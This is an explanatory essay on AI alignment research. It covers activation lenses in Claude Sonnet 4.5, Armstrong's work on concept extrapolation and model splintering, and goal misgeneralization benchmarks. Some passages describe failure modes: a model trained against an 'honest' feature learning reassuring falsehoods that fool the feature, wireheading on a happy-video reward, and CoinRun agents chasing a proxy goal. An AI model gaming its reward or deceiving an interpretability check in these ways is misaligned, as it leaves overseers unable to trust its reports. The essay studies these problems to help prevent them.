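Here h_ℓ is the activation vector at that layer, and h_final is the one at the last layer, from which the model produces its next word. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ affects h_final, and E averages this over many positions in 1,000 pieces of text. Averaging picks out directions that generally lead to a word, rather than ones that do so only in a single context.

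In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said it had thought of rugby. In another experiment, they asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" partway through the word "crookedly".

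At any moment, the directions the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's full representation of each of various concepts into the part that these directions could express and the remainder. The expressible part contained only about 6–7% of the representation's variance. Yet swapping it for another concept's expressible part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

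This helps with finding a concept because it gives a word for a variable and good evidence that the variable affects what the model reports. Another of their results limits its use for ELK. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model correctly predicted one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked the model which part of speech would come next. The model can therefore use information without representing it in the form the lens detects. Likewise, a predictor could use the fact that somebody had tampered with a camera without "tampered" ever appearing in the lens.

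The lens also can't distinguish a translator from a simulator by itself. It identifies a direction by the words the model tends to output, and the model learned to output those words from people. A direction that makes the model output "safe" might track whether people are safe or whether people would describe them as safe.

### Using a feature as a reward

Once researchers have found a variable for a valued concept, they could use it in training, for instance by rewarding a model more the more strongly its "honest" feature is active. Training would then exploit errors in the feature that a test might miss. If honest answers activate it at a strength of 8 and a certain kind of reassuring falsehood activates it at 9, training will favour the falsehood. Training can also change the network so that the feature is active more often, whether or not the model is being honest. Reading the feature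 from a frozen copy of the network would prevent this change, but the model could still learn to give dishonest answers that activate the feature in the copy.

Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's features less directly, by training it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they hadn't trained that behaviour. The lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" there, and removing these representations largely reversed the improvement.

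The training target was what the model wrote, not how active any feature was, so the researchers could still use the features afterwards to investigate why the model's behaviour had changed. A feature used as the reward is much less useful for this, because training would have raised its activity whether or not the model had become more honest.

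## Extending a concept to situations it was not formed for

A variable inside a network can match a human concept in every case anyone has tested and still fail to match it in a new kind of case. Sometimes this is because the variable is wrong there, and sometimes it is because the concept doesn't determine a correct answer.

Causal grounding and preference grounding differ most in these unfamiliar cases. Temperature has a definite value even inside a star, where a household thermometer would be useless, so an AI's symbol for temperature can represent it correctly or incorrectly. Whether something in a new situation is "natural" or "good" may have no definite answer until someone decides how to extend those concepts.

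### Identical cows

In *Web of connotations: bleggs, rubes, thermostats and beliefs*, Armstrong points out that trees and animals are clearly natural, while swords and phones clearly aren't. But suppose four cows have exactly the same genes. Engineers edited the first cow's genes in a laboratory, so it isn't natural. Farmers bred the second over many generations, so it arguably is. The third evolved in the wild, so it certainly is. The fourth also evolved in the wild, but under pressures that people had caused, and whether it is natural may depend on whether they foresaw or intended the result. We could know everything about this cow's history and still not know whether to call it natural.

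Armstrong doesn't think this makes the word "natural" meaningless. Anyone can say which of an oak tree, a louse, an aircraft carrier and a window are natural. Similarly, the rules of football work well even though they don't cover players with jetpacks. When new cases keep coming up, people revise their definitions. Formula One's definition of a racing car, for example, gets steadily more complicated, partly to stop the sport from turning into rocket racing.

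Some definitions are wrong because they don't fit the examples people have in mind, such as a definition of "chair" that includes a phone whenever somebody sits on it. A commenter objected that a phone might make an excellent chair for a two-legged creature the size of a hamster, and that starting from human categories could hide more general ones that people and AIs share. Armstrong replied that he deliberately favours the human view because he is trying to work out human values. That seems right for preference grounding, where an error is a departure from what a person meant.

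The vagueness matters more once an AI optimises for the concept. Armstrong notes that most unnatural things have a close substitute that is arguably natural. An AI allowed to produce only natural cows could arrange evolutionary pressures that produce the cow it would otherwise have engineered.

### Two ways to extend "good"

"Good" applies in a wider range of situations than "natural", at least when we use it to describe people. In ordinary life, a good person is usually also kind, loyal, truthful and considerate, and these traits make up much of the word's connotations. It is less clear what a good AI would be, and Armstrong describes two ways to extend the word.

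He calls the narrow extension "EAGood", after effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with the resources they have. It reduces goodness to a few principles that seem attractive on reflection, such as the philosopher Peter Singer's view that a victim's distance from us doesn't matter. This makes it close to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare. The broad extension, "MundaneGood", keeps the connotations of goodness. To construct it, someone would have to define loyalty, kindness, honesty and the rest, combine the definitions, and then extend the combination.

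Suppose you want to leave an elderly relative in the care of a good AI. An AI that is good in the broad sense would look after them as a good person would. One that is good in the narrow sense would help only if helping increased total welfare, and it might quickly kill your relative if doing so benefited everyone else enough.

Armstrong concludes that an AI with a broad goal is easier to predict, because it will probably keep even the properties of goodness that nobody thought to list. This seems too optimistic, because an unlisted property survives only if it still occurs together with the listed ones, and in unfamiliar situations it often doesn't.

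Narrow extensions can also be very successful. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which is rigorously defined but no longer closely matches the feeling of heat. Physicists can accept that tradeoff, but someone who wants a comfortable room may not, because they also care about humidity and draughts.

### Repairing "natural"

Armstrong's 2019 plan for combining a person's preferences includes several remedies for concepts that don't apply clearly to new situations. One is to replace the concept with those of its connotations that are easier to apply. For example, people who want natural products often assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and it is usually easier to say whether something new is healthy than whether it is natural.

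Suppose a shopper prefers natural food, and an AI works out that "healthy" is worth 5 to them, "traditional" 3 and "non-polluting" 2. It then compares two kinds of beef:

| | Healthy (5) | Traditional (3) | Non-polluting (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From cattle on a farm | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Grown from cells in a factory | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |

The AI can now rank the two without deciding which is natural. But the list may leave out what the shopper cares about most, such as eating something nobody designed.

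The AI therefore needs to know the reason for the preference. Someone who opposes artificial genetic modification might accept the same change through selective breeding if they object only to the laboratory technique, but they would find breeding no better if they dislike people redesigning animals at all.

Another remedy is to consult meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. In Armstrong's plan, these raise or lower the weights of ordinary preferences. If the shopper wishes they were less suspicious of new technology, the AI might reduce the weight of "traditional" from 3 to 1. The farm beef then scores 6 and the factory beef still scores 7. But meta-preferences contain concepts too, and "suspicious of new technology" may also be hard to apply to technologies nobody has imagined. Armstrong acknowledges a version of this problem on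 AXRP, saying that judging whether a concept has extended *well* depends on values that must also be extended.

Giving less weight to answers about extreme situations, as Armstrong does, also helps, because concepts may no longer apply there. If plants turned out to be conscious, for example, they might no longer be plants as we understand them. The method would also slightly penalize ambiguous extreme situations, so the AI would avoid them unless it had a good reason not to. Armstrong admits that the method imposes this caution even on people who feel completely certain about such cases.

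The penalty makes sense for situations we can easily avoid, but it helps much less once we are in one. If an AI halves the weight of every preference about living in space, those preferences count for less relative to preferences about life on Earth, but the AI still ranks different space colonies in the same order.

### When a model splinters

Armstrong calls breakdowns of this kind model splintering. A model splinters when the features or concepts used to define a goal stop working in a new model of the world. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer from the company Aligned AI, defines the term as the ability to safely extend a concept, feature or goal from a narrow context to a more general one. Value extrapolation is the special case where the concept is a goal or preference.

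In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of features F, the environments E where it applies, and a probability distribution Q that predicts some features from others. For a simple model of gases, F includes pressure, volume and temperature, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q is the ideal gas law. A better model adds the volume taken up by the molecules, which differs from gas to gas. It can therefore distinguish a litre of oxygen from a litre of nitrogen, which were both just "a litre of gas" in the simple model.

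Now suppose someone wrote a reward function R for the old model. Let q be the map that turns an environment in the new model back into an old one by dropping the added features. A new reward function R\* is a refactoring of R if

R\*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that corresponds to an old one. The difficulty is that R usually has many refactorings. Suppose an AI has seen only red cubes and blue eggs, and its reward is the number of red objects. Its new model also includes shape. The table shows how much each object adds to the reward under three refactorings:

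| Reward function | Red cube | Blue egg | Red egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of red objects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of cubes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the number of cubes, minus the number of red objects | 1 | 0 | −1 |

All three agree until a red egg appears. Armstrong says a reward function splinters when its *natural* refactorings disagree. He specifies "natural" to rule out contrived refactorings, such as one that counts every red object except one particular cube. He leaves some freedom in how to measure naturalness, but simplicity is a large part of it.

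On AXRP, Armstrong said he wasn't sure the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool, because it is so general that it is easy to construct examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. It still gives an AI a sensible signal for when to slow down or ask for help, though it doesn't show whether anybody knows the answer. If a robot flips a Lego brick over instead of stacking it on another, people can immediately see the mistake, and more feedback will fix it. But if people are unsure themselves, there is no existing answer to find by asking more of them.

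Armstrong's example of the second problem is honour. If Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour, he would probably have thought of honour as one clear thing. The concept has since split into reputation, chastity, revenge, personal integrity and much else, and it isn't obvious which of these the AI should have kept as its goal.

Armstrong also describes an extension that he thinks went well. The claim that "all men are created equal" eventually led, fairly directly, to votes for women. Most people today would agree that this was good, but we judge it by the values we ended up with, and many of the men who signed the original statement might have called it a mistake.

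*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats such changes as normal, since concepts split, merge and get new names as people gain experience and revise their explanations. It suggests that people share a concept by passing on a "seed", which grows into the intended concept because they live in the same world. For example, pointing at a few chairs is usually enough to teach someone "chair". This account is plausible for everyday objects, but honour developed into different concepts in different societies, and a seed gives even less guidance in a world nobody has experienced.

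### Happy people or videos of them

Armstrong's best-known example of splintering is an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. It might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should make more videos of happy people. The people who chose the videos clearly meant the first, so the choice between them has a right answer, unlike the question about the fourth cow.

The second goal fits the training data perfectly. Armstrong calls pursuing it wireheading, which means taking control of the measure of success instead of achieving what it was supposed to measure. He still thinks the first goal should be fairly easy to find. On AXRP, he argues that an AI with a good model of the world will already represent people and their moods, and that these explain the videos much better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

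In 2022, Armstrong proposed that the AI could keep both reward functions instead of choosing one, and apply diminishing returns to each, so that the first happy person or the first video counts for more than the billionth. It might then fill much of the universe with videos, but it would also make people happy. He concluded that solving value extrapolation would solve symbol grounding "at least in part".

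Logarithms are one way to get diminishing returns. Suppose the AI divides its resources between people, who get a share h, and videos, who get the rest. It gives the two goals weights w and 1 − w, and maximises

w log h + (1 − w) log(1 − h)

The best choice is h = w. If the AI assigns only a 10% probability to the goal being happy people, it still devotes a tenth of its resources to them. Without the logarithms, it would devote all its resources to videos.

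One commenter said this was more an argument that value alignment doesn't require solving symbol grounding than a solution to it. That is fair, because the AI never decides what the videos were meant to show, though that might not matter if the method worked.

A more serious objection is that the proposal works in a tiny world with two hypotheses, but a realistic model would contain exponentially many, so the weight on the "happy people" hypothesis could be exponentially small. Another commenter replied that there would also be exponentially many versions of that hypothesis, and that their total weight is what matters. The first commenter answered that this helps only if the additional features are irrelevant.

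Suppose everyone in the videos is awake, free and with friends, and each hypothesis about the goal either requires or ignores each of these features. With 20 such features there are 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million, and only one requires all of the features. If the hypotheses have equal weights, an AI using a logarithmic rule would devote about a millionth of its resources to the goal we wanted. Adding an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the wallpaper, doubles the number of both good and bad hypotheses, so the share stays the same.

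This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. A goal that leaves out both wallpaper and friendship might still produce fairly happy people, and a sensible AI wouldn't give every hypothesis the same weight. Even so, diminishing returns aren't enough on their own. The AI also needs a good way to decide which hypotheses to take seriously.

### Goals that reverse

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, raised a related problem. Suppose an AI knows that Filan wants a high bank balance. It could infer that he always will, or that he will want a *low* balance once the Bitcoin blockchain, which grows nearly every day, reaches some new length. Both inferences fit everything he has done so far. After that point, no plan satisfies both, and averaging them would leave the AI indifferent to his balance.

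Armstrong agreed that combining goals works badly when they are exact opposites. An AI can make both paperclips and happy people, but it can't compromise between a goal of happiness and a goal of suffering. He said the combination rule was a placeholder, and that a preference for a low balance after a certain date should have left some trace in what Filan said or did.

Armstrong would also count sudden reversals as unlikely because they are more complicated, because other human values don't behave this way, and because people say they wouldn't want theirs to. When Filan asked how to put this into code, Armstrong suggested scoring each extrapolation on several such criteria and choosing the one with the best overall score. These are good reasons to reject the blockchain hypothesis, and they resemble the reasons for expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. But most of the protection then comes from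 assumptions about human values that someone has to build in.

Armstrong hoped to add one more assumption of this kind. He gave 40% odds that a formula could define wireheading well enough to exclude it, without referring to human values. A wireheading AI affects only the small part of the world that measures its reward, whereas the real goal usually concerns a much larger part.

### Smiling faces and coins

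Aligned AI, where Armstrong worked by 2022, began testing these ideas on image classifiers. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced a set of images called HappyFaces. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD". A classifier could therefore learn to classify the images by either the expression or the word. A second, unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word.

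The task is to use the unlabelled images to produce both classifiers, then choose between them by asking a person one question, such as whether a smiling face marked "SAD" is happy. Armstrong thinks producing the right candidate is harder than choosing it. He sees asking a person as a stopgap for today's systems, and thinks it won't work for much more capable ones.

The unlabelled images show which features can vary independently. Armstrong gives the example of images with one handwritten digit above another, where the labelled images always show two zeros or two ones. We see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each zero could also serve as a feature. Separating the top digit from the bottom one is useful if the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, whereas separating left halves from right halves is useful if they join the left half of one digit to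 the right half of another.

HappyFaces is harder than some earlier tests in one respect, because its labels contain no evidence about which feature matters. In the Waterbirds images from 2020, most water birds appear against water but a few don't, so the labels contain some evidence. HappyFaces is easy in another respect. A commenter suggested sorting the unlabelled images into four groups, finding the two that match the labelled images, and assigning the other two in each of the two possible ways. This works because somebody designed the images to have exactly two features that matter, which nobody can do for happiness in the distant future.

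*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. Their only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, a trained agent still skilfully avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

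The more often the coin appeared in a random place during training, the less often agents ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. This is encouraging, but someone had to realise that the coin's position mattered and be able to change it.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes Aligned AI's test of its own agent, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). Agents first trained for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin on the right. ACE then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere. It received no rewards there, but it did get a single bit of information about which of two candidate rewards to follow. A "prudent" version didn't get this bit and maximised the average of the two rewards.

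A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent that only runs right will still bump into some coins. ACE turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, which is better evidence that ACE was pursuing the coin.

These experiments deal with cases where people know the answer. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more generally that people and AI systems must share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. This order makes sense for coins, since an agent that can't tell a coin from a wall can't want the coin. It works less well for "natural", because people have no finished concept for the AI to share, and deciding whether the fourth cow counts as natural already depends partly on what we value.

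### Experiences nobody can test for

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI alignment, commented that he couldn't tell which physical systems have the positive experiences he values. He added that people seem to tackle such questions by "doing philosophy". If we better understood what that involves, perhaps we could program or teach an AI to do it.

Armstrong seems to have underestimated the problem in thinking that the web of connotations was the place to solve it. Among people, happy experiences go along with smiling, saying that one is happy, certain brain activity, and trying to repeat whatever caused them. Suppose a computer program says that it is happy and tries to repeat what it was doing, but has no face and no brain. Only half of the connotations are present, and we can't tell from the web which half matters.

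The remedies for "natural" don't work well here either. Calling the fourth cow natural is a choice, and it's hard to see what we could have got wrong. But we could be wrong in deciding that the program is happy, because there may be nothing it is like to be that program. An AI that acted on our decision could fill the world with programs that feel nothing. Many philosophers would say that there is a fact about this even if nobody can discover it, which makes consciousness more like temperature without a thermometer. Others think the concept of consciousness is as unfinished as "natural". Which view is right is itself a philosophical question.

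### What a ranking leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right thing to extend. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences miss the "thick" content of those values. A thick concept, such as cruelty, both describes and evaluates. Calling someone cruel tells the listener roughly what they did and condemns it.

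Suppose two people both prefer milk from the bred cow to milk from the engineered one. One distrusts laboratories, and the other thinks the engineering made the animal suffer. If engineers found a painless method, only the second person should change their mind. An AI could predict this from their reasons but not from their rankings alone.

Armstrong's plan partly avoids the criticism, because it examines what drives a preference and also collects connotations and meta-preferences. But it combines them into a single utility function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them. For a case like the fourth cow, the most accurate answer might be that the person has no view yet.

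They propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. These standards would still require extending concepts. A "good assistant" may be as hard to define in strange situations as a good person, and Armstrong describes making an AI accept correction as a matter of extending the idea of a well-intentioned assistant. But when a concept doesn't settle a new case, negotiation gives people a way to decide how to extend it, whereas an AI that assumed they already had an answer would decide for them.
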